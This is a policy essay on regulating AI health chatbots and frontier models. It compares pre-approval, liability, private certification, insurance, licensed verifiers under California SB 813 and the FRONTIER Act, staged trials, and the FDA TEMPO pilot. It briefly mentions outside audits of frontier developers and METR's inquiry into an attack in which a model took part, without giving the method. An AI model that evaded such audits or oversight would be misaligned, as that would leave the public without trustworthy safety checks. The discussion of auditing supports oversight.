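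As an alternative, Chilson and Thierer proposed in 2023 having agencies that already know the field regulate particular applications, such as medical devices. This is a good reason not to license ChatGPT as a whole, but a much weaker reason to exempt an AI therapist from FDA review, which is the kind of regulation by application they recommended.

### Free speech and political pressure

Chilson and Thierer think an approval process like the one for drugs, if applied to systems that produce text, would probably be a prior restraint. In American law, that is a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak or publish. The First Amendment makes such rules very hard to defend in court, even where the government may punish the same speech afterwards.

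Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, compares releasing AI models to publishing. Laws against defamation and fraud hold people responsible for what they publish but do not require them to submit it for review first. Castro observes that even the narrow exception for books by former national security officials has led to years of disputes over delays and cuts.

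Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. States also require psychotherapists to have licenses, even though their work is mostly talking. The constitutional objection seems stronger against reviewing a chatbot's political answers than against testing its answers for lethal doses.

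The objection also threatens the alternative to review, because people injured by a chatbot's answer may be unable to sue if the answer has the same protection as a book. Two readers who relied on a mushroom guide ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants, and in 1991 a federal appeals court rejected their claims against the publisher.

A government could also abuse the power to refuse release for political ends. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue could extract concessions, including limits on a model's output. China's political checks on chatbots make this concern credible.

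Yet a government can apply such pressure without an approval regime, as the US export controls on Anthropic's models showed in June. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) opposes FDA-style approval but concedes that a formal process would at least provide due process, some predictability and oversight by Congress. In their follow-up, *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, Chilson and Thierer similarly ask Congress for a law with clear standards and transparent procedures. They still oppose licensing but found that companies had little protection without formal rules.

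### The American lead over China

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", argues that restrictions endanger the American lead in AI. After the government restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to delay a broad release, he wrote that President Trump had been right to pursue a pro-innovation strategy and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Earlier in June, he had put the lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

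If that estimate is right, a six-month review of every model could use up most or all of the lead in products on the market. Castro adds that American companies would bear the burden while anyone could still download foreign models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce similarly warns that a badly designed FDA framework could let foreign competitors take the lead in medical AI.

However, a company can keep training its next model during a review before release, so making customers wait a month need not set its research back a month. The company does lose revenue and the chance to learn from users during that time. Chinese companies face delays too, because they must register public chatbots with their own regulator. A short wait might affect the contest over frontier models, but testing an American therapy app seems unlikely to decide it.

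### What would replace review

Suppose a chatbot starts recommending doses that are too high for children. A pharmacist notices and reports it, the developer reproduces the error and adds a check, and by the next day every user gets the right dose. If a child has already been hurt, the family sues, and the prospect of paying damages gives other developers a reason to look for the same fault. A reviewer might have missed the error before release, and could not have fixed it any faster.

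This argument is weakest where it relies on a pharmacist to catch a wrong dose of a child's medicine, because nobody with training sees the dose if the medicine is already at home. The developer may have a record of the conversation but does not know the child's weight or what happened afterwards. Developers could search conversations for dangerous answers and ask users what happened, though that would mean examining some very private exchanges.

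American law already lets developers release general-purpose chatbots first, but it provides only some of the means to correct harm afterwards. The FDA's reporting duties for device makers do not apply to general-purpose chatbots, and those in the state frontier laws cover only critical safety incidents. Chilson and Thierer (2023) point to agencies that can recall unsafe products and to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims. An agency can use these powers only if it knows about the harm and has authority over the product, so a serious policy of correcting afterwards would probably need new reporting rules.

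### The Paragon surveillance proposal

The most detailed plan for monitoring medical AI comes from Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, published by the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy research group. They start from the fact that some AI devices give different outputs for the same input, or change as they learn from new data. A device may therefore pass its tests and go wrong a year later. Their plan keeps the FDA's premarket validation, which they call necessary but not sufficient, and adds voluntary monitoring once hospitals are using the device:

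1. Hospitals and manufacturers sort devices by how badly a patient could be hurt and how likely the outputs are to vary. The signs of variability include continued learning after release, unrepresentative or AI-generated training data, and a language model that accepts ambiguous questions.
2. For low-risk or predictable devices, hospitals use the safety reporting they already have, adapted to record problems with AI.
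3. For devices that keep learning, the manufacturer repeats the tests it submitted to the FDA after one, three, six and 12 months, and then every year. Unstable devices should fail early, and reusing the old test data keeps the cost down.
4. For devices whose design makes their outputs vary, such as those built on language models, hospitals continuously track errors in real use. These include missed diagnoses, false alarms and invented facts.
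5. Software extracts summary figures from each hospital, without patients' identities, and sends them to a shared registry. If one hospital has bad results, the cause may be its staff training or its patients. If many do, the device itself is the likelier cause.
6. Hospitals and the manufacturer examine a bad trend first and report it to the FDA if the device seems responsible.

The registry is the best part of the plan, because a single hospital may see too few errors to recognize a pattern. Repeating the original tests is less useful, because it can reveal that a device has changed but not that the original tests missed something. Letting manufacturers help decide which trends are caused by the device gives them a chance to blame the hospital.

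Participation is voluntary, and Coleman and Pencina expect fear of lawsuits to encourage it. The learned intermediary rule can shield a device's manufacturer from liability when a doctor who knew the risks chose the device for the patient. Coleman and Pencina argue that the rule would not protect makers of complex AI whose workings doctors cannot assess. The risk of being sued gives manufacturers a reason to watch for problems, but a company with a bad product might prefer not to collect evidence against itself.

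Coleman and Pencina acknowledge the government's limits. The FDA can order postmarket studies only in certain circumstances and lacks the staff to expand them much. Its Sentinel system, which searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm, has detected bleeding risks from blood thinners but has also had failures. Under another program, the FDA kept many reports of device problems from the public until 2019.

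Their paper also gives an example of how long an error can last without an outside check. A 2021 study found that a widely adopted sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, performed "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. The FDA does not review tools of that kind, and monitoring found the problem only after doctors had been using the tool on patients.

The proposal depends on hospitals, which have records of what the AI said and what happened to the patient. When someone at home asks ChatGPT about a headache, no hospital compares the answer with the outcome. So the proposal is a good model for an AI device on a ward, but it offers much less for the chatbots that most people consult.

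### Liability in court

According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks argues that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies. The European Union's new strict liability rules, which take effect on December 9, 2026, move toward relying on liability. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. However, the EU is keeping its certification of medical software alongside these rules.

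Courts have one clear advantage over a reviewer because they judge harm that has already happened instead of guessing at it. Lyons expects lawsuits to show case by case which designs injure people, and industry standards to develop from the results. Lyons admits that this is "slower and messier" than licensing but thinks it would adapt better as the technology changes.

Courts are slow, which is a serious defect when the product changes every few months. If a case takes four years, the court may rule on a model that the developer withdrew three years earlier. Chilson and Thierer's complaint about obsolete audits applies at least as well to verdicts. Companies may still act early because they expect to pay damages later, but only if they can predict what courts will decide, and the law on chatbots is new. Families have sued over deaths that followed conversations with chatbots, and those cases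 will settle some of the open legal questions.

Money can pay for a patient's care or support a family, which approval before release does not do by itself. But money cannot undo a stroke in someone who stopped taking a blood thinner on a chatbot's advice, and correcting the chatbot afterwards protects only later users.

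## The case for private assurance in place of government review

Lawsuits and recalls usually begin after someone is hurt, while government review can delay a good service. Supporters of private assurance hope to avoid both problems. Auditors, certifiers and insurers would check AI services, and companies would pay for the checks because customers wanted them. A company that skipped the checks could still release its product. The plan works only if companies lose money when they sell services with flaws that customers cannot see. Since 1970, economists have studied whether they do.

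### Hidden quality

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* describes what can happen when sellers know how good a product is and buyers do not. Akerlof wrote about used cars, but the reasoning also applies to health chatbots.

Suppose half the chatbots on sale are good and half are bad. A good one is worth $10 a month to a user and costs $8 a month to provide, because its maker pays doctors to test it. A bad one is worth $4 and costs $2. Users who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $7. At that price the makers of good chatbots lose money, so they leave the market. Users then realize that only bad chatbots remain, and they will pay no more than $4.

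Many users would have paid $9 for a good chatbot, and its maker would have sold it to them at that price. When people can't tell which services are good, they can therefore miss out on good ones even if no regulator delays a release. Akerlof mentioned several remedies, including guarantees, brand names and licenses.

### When a reputation is enough

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler in 1981, and Carl Shapiro in 1983, worked out when a good name will keep a company honest. In a simple version of their models, a company can secretly cut quality and keep the savings for one year. Customers then find out and never come back. The company does better by keeping quality high if

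(p − c_H) / r ≥ c_H − c_L

Here p is the company's yearly revenue, c_H is the yearly cost of high quality, c_L is the yearly cost of low quality, and r is the interest rate. The left side is the value today of all the future profit the company would lose. The right side is what it saves by cheating once.

For example, a health chatbot might bring in $24 million a year and cost $20 million to run well. Without clinical testing and human reviewers, it would cost $10 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the future profit from running it well is worth $4 million divided by 0.10, or $40 million. Cheating would save $10 million, which is less than the value of that future profit, so the company keeps testing.

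The company keeps testing only because it charges more than its costs. If competition pushed its revenue down to $20 million, it would have no future profit to lose and would cut the testing. In this example, it needs a profit of at least $1 million a year to have enough reason to continue. Shapiro explained why new competitors do not eliminate that profit. A newcomer has to sell good quality at the price of bad quality until customers trust it, and its later profit makes up for that early loss.

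Many AI companies are not yet profitable. The hope of future profit can have the same effect as current profit, but a startup with six months of cash left may care much more about this year's savings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) question how far market discipline can ensure safety in an industry that may be years from profitability.

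The argument also depends on customers being able to notice bad quality, trace it to the seller and leave. Someone who pays for a chatbot by the month can leave easily, but it is harder for a hospital that has built one into its records system. Problems are easy to trace when people use a developer's own chatbot. When they use a therapy app built on another company's model, they may blame the app and never learn who supplied the model.

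Users would find it hard to notice a cut in testing, because medical advice is a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after use. In the example above, the company saves $10 million by cutting testing and loses $40 million if users notice. The cut is therefore profitable on average if the chance that they notice is less than one in four.

The chance could easily be that low. Suppose the cut raises the share of heart attacks the chatbot fails to recognize from 2 percent to 3 percent. Each affected family sees only one death and can't tell from it that the failure rate has risen. Users notice whether a chatbot is quick, friendly and willing to answer, so they may even prefer one that wrongly reassures them. Reputation should better deter shocking failures, such as a chatbot encouraging suicide in a transcript that is later published.

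### Certifiers and who pays them

A certifier can learn what no single user can by giving every chatbot the same 10,000 descriptions of heart attacks and comparing the results. It can then certify the chatbots that do well. In the example based on Akerlof's model, the maker of a good chatbot could spend up to $2 per user per month on a trusted certificate and still cover its costs at a price of $10.

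A product's maker usually pays to have it certified. Users have little reason to pay, since each can wait for somebody else to buy the test results and then read them for free. But a certifier that depends on fees from the companies it examines may be tempted to pass a bad product.

The usual answer is that the certifier has its own reputation to protect. If it earns $200,000 a year from each of 50 clients, refusing one bad product may cost it $200,000 a year, while a scandal could cost it all $10 million. The argument is much weaker if one client supplies half the income, which could easily happen with frontier models because so few companies build them.

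This argument also assumes somebody would discover the bad certificate. Patients are poorly placed to do that, for the same reason they needed a certifier. Hospitals, insurers and researchers have a better chance because they can compare results across many patients.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. People who move between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting the new job. The group also wants alternatives to having the audited company pay. Anthropic has suggested government funding or a shared fund, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026).

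Evaluators can depend on AI companies for more than fees. The nonprofit evaluator METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, reports that METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Few outside investigators could do such work without the company's help, though the gift does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

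For people waiting for a useful service, private certification has two advantages over an approval regime. First, a company can sell a service while seeking certification, so a hospital can insist on a certified service and a person with no other source of help can take the risk of using an uncertified one. Second, a slow certifier loses clients to a faster one, whereas a company waiting for the FDA has no other agency to turn to. Unfortunately, a strict certifier can also lose clients to a lenient one.

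### Regulatory markets

People use "private assurance" for two different plans. In one, certificates backed only by the certifier's reputation replace government review. In the other, the government licenses and supervises the certifiers, and it may also require companies to hire them. Many prominent advocates support only the second plan.

They include Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose company would be among those regulated. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system that would work like this:

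1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, apply for licenses by showing that their methods achieve those results.
3. Every company in the field must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets requirements, tests the company's products and may collect fines.
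5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator whose clients do badly.

The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the license sets the level of safety they must deliver. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, already contained this rule. The plan depends on it, because companies would otherwise pick the most lenient regulator.

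Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that engineers who could build better tools for testing it will do so only if they can sell them. But they object to leaving the rules to industry. They argue that private bodies may be a good choice to set standards for screw threads, but that people accountable to voters should decide what is fair or how much risk is acceptable. The international standard for managing AI lets each business set its own objectives. Hadfield and Clark had to pay about $2,500 to read 14 AI standards, under a license that forbade them to share copies.

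The proposal's most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. An expert panel would license only testers whose work gives high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make certain toxins. The panel would start with that general principle and add precise measures as it learned more.

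A government might require health chatbots to tell 98 percent of people who describe a stroke to call an ambulance, and let private regulators work out how to test for that. Checking the regulators is difficult because officials cannot count the strokes a chatbot misses as easily as they can count car crashes. They could use secret test conversations instead, which would catch regulators who do no real work but reveal little about harms that build up over months of conversation.

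Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other risks. A field with only two or three companies cannot support several competing regulators, which is more of a problem for frontier models than for therapy apps. A regulator might also help its clients cheat to keep their business. Supervising five or ten regulators should be easier than supervising 1,000 companies, but the government would still need money and experts to do it. They cite credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings about weak oversight.

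### Independent verification organizations

American lawmakers have taken up a version of this idea under the name "independent verification organization", or IVO. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), California's SB 813 originally offered developers protection from civil liability for harm caused by an AI system, in exchange for having the system certified by a designated private body. This protection would make certificates very attractive to developers. It would also deny compensation to people injured by a certified product and remove one of the developer's reasons to keep improving it.

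The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, dropped the immunity. In court, an audit that meets the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the statute's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

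No company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). California will vouch for the verifiers' competence, but demand for them will have to come from customers, insurers and cautious lawyers. The law covers AI systems in general, so both frontier developers and makers of therapy apps could use an IVO.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that companies need to comply with state law. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, a much weaker safeguard.

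California chose this route after several attempts to require audits failed. An early version of its 2025 law on companion chatbots would have required operators to undergo regular outside audits, but the final law dropped that requirement. Business groups opposing one of the bills called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" as a profession, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The two new laws address that complaint by building the profession before requiring anyone to use it.

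Illinois instead required the audits first. Its law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", as the Assembly Committee notes, but AI has few of those yet. Each report must describe the auditor's methods and how it handles conflicts of interest, which should at least help readers spot a careless audit.

A bill in Congress would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, after circulating the Great American AI Act as a draft. According to BillTrack50, the IVOs would continually assess whether these developers adequately control catastrophic risks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override many state rules on auditing, but not state consumer protection laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)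 lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" because they are private. They can pay higher salaries and change their methods without a formal rulemaking. Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, likes the bill because it licenses competing verifiers without writing one testing method into law. But an IVO that needs permission to change its methods could become as slow as an agency, so its speed will depend partly on the terms of its license.

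Private testers can be part of an approval regime. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for qualified outside parties to test frontier models for specific dangers, and for release to be "blocked or reversed" if a model fails. Two years earlier, Anthropic had wanted to develop outside testing gradually before settling on legal requirements.

### Audits of frontier developers

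Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as a think tank that aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. It does not sell audits. The Decoder reports that it raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

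*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and coauthors from many organizations, proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second, which the paper recommends as the next goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically possible.

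Buyers could use these levels to judge how much to trust a certificate. Without them, a hospital might treat two audits as equal even though one firm had read internal records and interviewed staff and the other had only questioned the chatbot. The audits would cover more than weapons and hacking, because the paper also lists false medical information, addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm as risks.

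An audit can go out of date within days if the developer changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Software would monitor for changes between full audits. If that worked, a developer could update its chatbot without waiting for a new review, and users would know when the old findings no longer applied.

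The paper accepts that markets may not be able to do all this alone, because some developers have no business customers who could demand an audit and others may gain by cutting corners. It therefore calls for a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The body could set standards, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. The paper also suggests that governments require audits of the AI they buy for health care and defense, which would create demand for audits without forcing every developer to take part.

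### Certification in health care

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is the main attempt to build private assurance for medicine. Its backers include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. In late 2023 its leaders proposed a national network of laboratories that would test whether medical AI was fair, effective and safe. CHAI certified two laboratories (Becker's Hospital Review, *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*) but later abandoned the network (Fierce Healthcare, *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*).

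Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health and human services in the Trump administration, called CHAI a potential "cartel" that could pressure startups to join. In the *Washington Examiner* op-ed "Harnessing AI to make America healthy again", department leaders wrote that they would not let any private group act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator". Their worry has some basis. If every hospital insists on the same certificate, and large companies help write its requirements, a small competitor faces much the same barrier as under a license, but without a legal right to appeal.

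CHAI announced a partnership in June 2025 with the Joint Commission, an independent body that accredits hospitals, and the two later published guidance on using AI responsibly. On June 1, 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for health care organizations that covers governance, data management, bias, safety monitoring and staff training. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification.

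The certificate covers the hospital. According to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), the program does not evaluate individual AI products or determine what they are suitable for. A certified hospital should be better at spotting a bad tool, but it still has to find out for itself whether the tool works. The program also does not help someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home. CHAI has working groups on mental health and general health chatbots, which could eventually lead to standards for those products.

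Other organizations have started or announced their own certificates, and Fierce Healthcare describes the resulting market as fractured. John Halamka, who runs the Mayo Clinic's technology platform, and Paul Cerrato think this is bad for patients. They write in *Can We Find an Ethical Approach to AI's Future?* that without a shared basic test, each health system builds its own, which leaves gaps and delays useful tools. So the lack of a common review can also slow access, at least where a hospital decides what patients may use.

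### Insurance

An insurer has a more direct reason to be careful than a certifier, because it pays when things go wrong. Suppose a company that sells a therapy chatbot has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit, so its insurer expects to pay $1 million a year. If an audit and the repairs that follow reduce the chance to 0.5 percent, the expected payment falls to $250,000. The insurer can then take up to $750,000 off the premium, which gives the company a financial reason to spend $300,000 on the audit and repairs even if no government orders them.

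The AI Underwriting Company, a startup that employs two coauthors of *Frontier AI Auditing*, sells this combination of audits and insurance for AI agents. Some other insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, while others offer special coverage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow. They expect insurance to help most with the ordinary risks of using AI products, since insurers can't easily set a price for a catastrophe that has never happened.

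Insurance also depends on the courts. An insurer pays only when someone brings a claim, so a death that nobody connects to a chatbot costs it nothing. A law that protected developers from lawsuits would remove the insurer's reason to ask for an audit.

Insurers can also keep useful services away from people. If hospitals buy only insured products and no insurer will cover a chatbot that talks to suicidal patients, hospitals will not offer it, however good it is. Insurers would compare premiums with possible claims, and would not count the lives the chatbot might save unless someone paid them to.

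## The case for limited review and provisional release

Insurers, certifiers and regulators all have to judge a new AI service before many people have used it. Supporters of provisional release would let some people use it under supervision, then decide whether to release it to everyone else. They argue that a government can vary which products it reviews, how long a review may last and how many people may use a product in the meantime, so it doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing.

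### Which products to review and for how long

Tiered review concentrates on products that could do serious harm. A government might review only models that can help people make biological weapons or break into computers, and health services that claim to diagnose or treat a disease. A chatbot that drafts letters could be released without review. Most developers would avoid the cost of review, and reviewers would have more time for the dangerous products.

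Regulators can also use tiers to decide how much evidence a product needs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's two-scale scheme for judging a device's risk and wants the agency to use the result when setting expectations for evidence. But it insists that the scheme exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Its support for tiered review therefore doesn't extend to the general-purpose chatbots that most people ask for health advice.

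A deadline keeps a review from lasting indefinitely, but its effect depends on what happens when it passes. American drug companies may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after they file their plans, unless the FDA objects. The plan that the Institute for Security and Technology commented on would likewise let AI developers go ahead once a deadline passes.

A rule that releases products automatically when their review runs late moves the risk of a slow review from the people waiting for the product to the people who will use it. If an agency receives 50 applications a month and can finish 20, the other 30 products go on sale without a review. Automatic release is therefore a reasonable default for a therapy app that its maker can switch off, but a poor one for a dangerous model whose files anyone could copy.

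### Why approval alone falls short

Economists have studied which combination of trials, approval and liability would serve the public best. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that chooses how novel to make an AI system. More novel systems are more useful, but their effects on other people are less certain. The developer can charge users the system's full value but bears only as much of the harm as any one household does.

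The developer can release the system to everyone at once or try it first on a very small group, which reveals exactly how harmful it is. If u measures the benefit, φ² the harm to each person and N the number of households, society gains from release only if

φ² ≤ u / (N + 1)

An unregulated developer will release the system whenever φ² ≤ u. In a country of a million households, it would therefore tolerate about a million times as much harm as society should.

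Requiring a trial and approving only systems whose benefits exceed their harms is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on either of two health services, and its earnings equal the benefit to users. The cautious service would earn $50 million and harm nobody. The ambitious one would earn $80 million, with a three in four chance of doing $60 million of harm to other people and a one in four chance of doing $100 million.

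After the trial, the regulator would approve the ambitious service if the harm were $60 million and refuse it if the harm were $100 million. The developer can expect to make $50 million from the ambitious service, which is three-quarters of $80 million, minus the $10 million cost. It would make only $40 million from the cautious one, so it builds the ambitious one. Society's expected gain is then $5 million instead of $40 million. The regulator judges the ambitious service correctly, but only after the developer has chosen not to build the cautious one.

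Mandatory testing without approval or liability works even worse. The developer would still release the ambitious service after learning that it does $100 million of harm, because other people would suffer the harm.

If the developer had to pay for all the harm, it could expect only $5 million from the ambitious service and would build the cautious one instead. In the model, full liability leads to the best outcome without any approval or required trial.

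But companies can go bankrupt, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider a developer that never pays more than its revenue. Such a developer cannot lose by releasing a system immediately, apart from its own small share of the harm, so it has too little reason to wait for a trial and builds systems that are too novel.

Requiring the trial solves both problems. Once everyone knows the harm, a developer that would have to hand over all its revenue gains nothing from a release. Mandatory testing with capped liability therefore produces the best outcome whenever a trial is worth holding, and no official has to approve the release.

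The drawback is that the public must also wait for products that were safe enough to release at once. Guerreiro and colleagues think this loss is small because a trial usually takes up little of a product's life. This argument is less convincing for AI models, which developers may replace after 10 to 15 months. A two-month trial would take 13 to 20 percent of that time. Their result also depends on courts being able to trace harm to the system, which is often impossible when the harm comes from bad medical advice.

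### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a different conclusion in a later version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This version starts with a system the developer has already designed, which removes the problem of excessive novelty. It also lets the developer sincerely believe that its system is safer than the regulator thinks, and assumes that the regulator cannot observe this belief.

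When a developer is more optimistic than the regulator, liability can fail even if the developer can pay in full. Suppose a service would earn $50 million and might do $1 billion of harm. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 1 percent expects to pay $10 million and releases the service. A regulator that puts the chance at 10 percent expects $100 million of harm and would want the developer to wait. The regulator could correct for this by taxing more optimistic developers more, but then every developer would overstate the risk to lower its tax.

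The solution that Guerreiro and colleagues derive has two stages:

1. The regulator compares the expected benefits of general release with the expected harms. If the benefits are larger, it permits release immediately. If not, it limits the system to a trial group.
2. After the trial, the regulator makes the comparison again with the new information. It then permits general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

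For example, a service might give each user $100 of benefit a year but have a 20 percent chance of a defect that does $600 of harm per user. The expected harm is $120 per user, so releasing the service to a million people would have an expected net cost of $20 million in the first year. A ban would also be a mistake, because the service probably has no defect. A one-year trial with 10,000 people has an expected net cost of only $200,000, and if it shows that there is no defect, a million people can have a service worth $100 million a year. If the chance of a defect were 10 percent, the expected harm would be $60, less than the benefit, and the regulator should skip the trial.

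The best size for the trial is

κ × min{(αΛN / κ)^(1/(1−α)), 1}

Here N is the number of potential users and κ is the number of participants that guarantees an answer. A trial with m participants gives an answer with probability (m/κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and describes how informative small trials are. Λ is the expected later gain per potential user from having the answer, divided by the expected loss per trial participant. The best trial size therefore increases with the number of potential users, up to κ, and decreases as taking part becomes more dangerous. In the example, Λ is $80 divided by $20, or 4, if both periods count equally. If κ is 10,000 and α is 0.5, the regulator should admit all 10,000 participants.

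The rule works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, because the regulator limits the number of users directly. However, the economists judge every outcome by the regulator's estimate of the risk. Their proof therefore doesn't show that the rule guards against a regulator who exaggerates every danger, which is the bias that critics of the FDA worry about most.

They also leave out the fixed cost of running a trial. They note that with such a cost, nobody would test or release some systems. A small company's therapy app could easily be one of those systems.

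Another assumption is that the developer can withdraw the system after the trial. If release is permanent, the rule becomes a single decision to permit the system if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. A developer that plans to publish a model's files could avoid that choice by first running a trial on its own servers.

The main version of the model concerns harm to people other than the user. An extension covers users who overlook harm to themselves, as people who take medical advice from a chatbot may do. If these users understood the danger, they would pay less for a risky service, which would make its developer more careful. Because they pay the full price instead, the case for a required trial is stronger.

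Financial regulators already use similar trials, called regulatory sandboxes. Since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. They say that people often doubted AI companies would limit a release to learn about its dangers, until Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos. OpenAI later staged its release of GPT-5.6 in a similar way at the government's request.

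### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA's TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot is the closest American health policy has come to the two-stage rule. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may ask the agency to exercise enforcement discretion over several requirements, mainly premarket authorization. The others include the permission normally needed to study an unauthorized device on people, informed consent rules, and review by medical research ethics committees. The FDA decides with each company which rules to set aside.

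Products must treat or help manage conditions in four areas:

- high blood pressure, abnormal cholesterol, obesity or prediabetes
- diabetes, chronic kidney disease or artery disease
- chronic muscle, bone or joint pain
- depression or anxiety

A clinician must supervise the treatment, and the product must not pose a potential serious risk to patients. The FDA expects to choose up to about ten American manufacturers in each area.

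TEMPO is tied to ACCESS, a payment model launched in July 2026 by Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65. ACCESS makes recurring payments to organizations that manage patients' chronic conditions. Morgan Lewis' *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025) explains that ACCESS links these payments to patients' results. The FDA sets its rules aside only when an ACCESS participant offers or uses the product for that care. A company still needs authorization to sell the same product as a treatment outside ACCESS.

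This connection gives companies a paying customer as well as permission, but it adds complications. Soon after the announcement, the FDA Law Blog's *You Better Move Fast* (2025) pointed out that companies could not tell whether they had to apply to both agencies, or whether Medicare had to accept a product before the FDA would consider it.

In return, companies must collect and report data on how patients do. The FDA suggests that applicants submit performance goals, a plan for the statistical analysis, and a schedule of interim reports, perhaps every six months, covering injuries and new risks. It expects companies to eventually use the data to apply for ordinary authorization. According to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, care providers must tell patients that the device is part of a pilot and get their consent, even though the FDA may set aside its own consent rules.

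By August 21, 2026, the FDA had chosen four companies, whose products Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* describes:

| Company | Product | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Program that turns glucose readings into advice and helps screen for diabetes | People with or at risk of prediabetes or type 2 diabetes |
| Cadence | Software that helps clinicians adjust blood pressure medication | Adults with stage 2 hypertension |
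| SonderMind | Smartphone app for use alongside therapy or medication | Adults aged 22 or over with moderate depression or anxiety |
| Limbic | Telephone therapy from an AI voice agent, called Unpacked | Medicare patients with significant depression or anxiety |

Accounts differ on which products in the pilot use generative AI. Becker's Behavioral Health names Cadence and Limbic, while *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, names Dexcom and Limbic. Either way, the pilot has gone further than ordinary review, through which the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI, according to MedTech Dive.

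### An AI therapist in the pilot

Limbic's patients have scheduled 20-minute calls with the voice agent and can also call at any hour. Licensed clinicians review the sessions, receive safety alerts as calls happen and can take over the treatment. Separate software checks a patient's words for signs of danger before they reach the language model, and sends anyone who seems at risk to a human. Software also checks each of the model's replies before the patient hears it.

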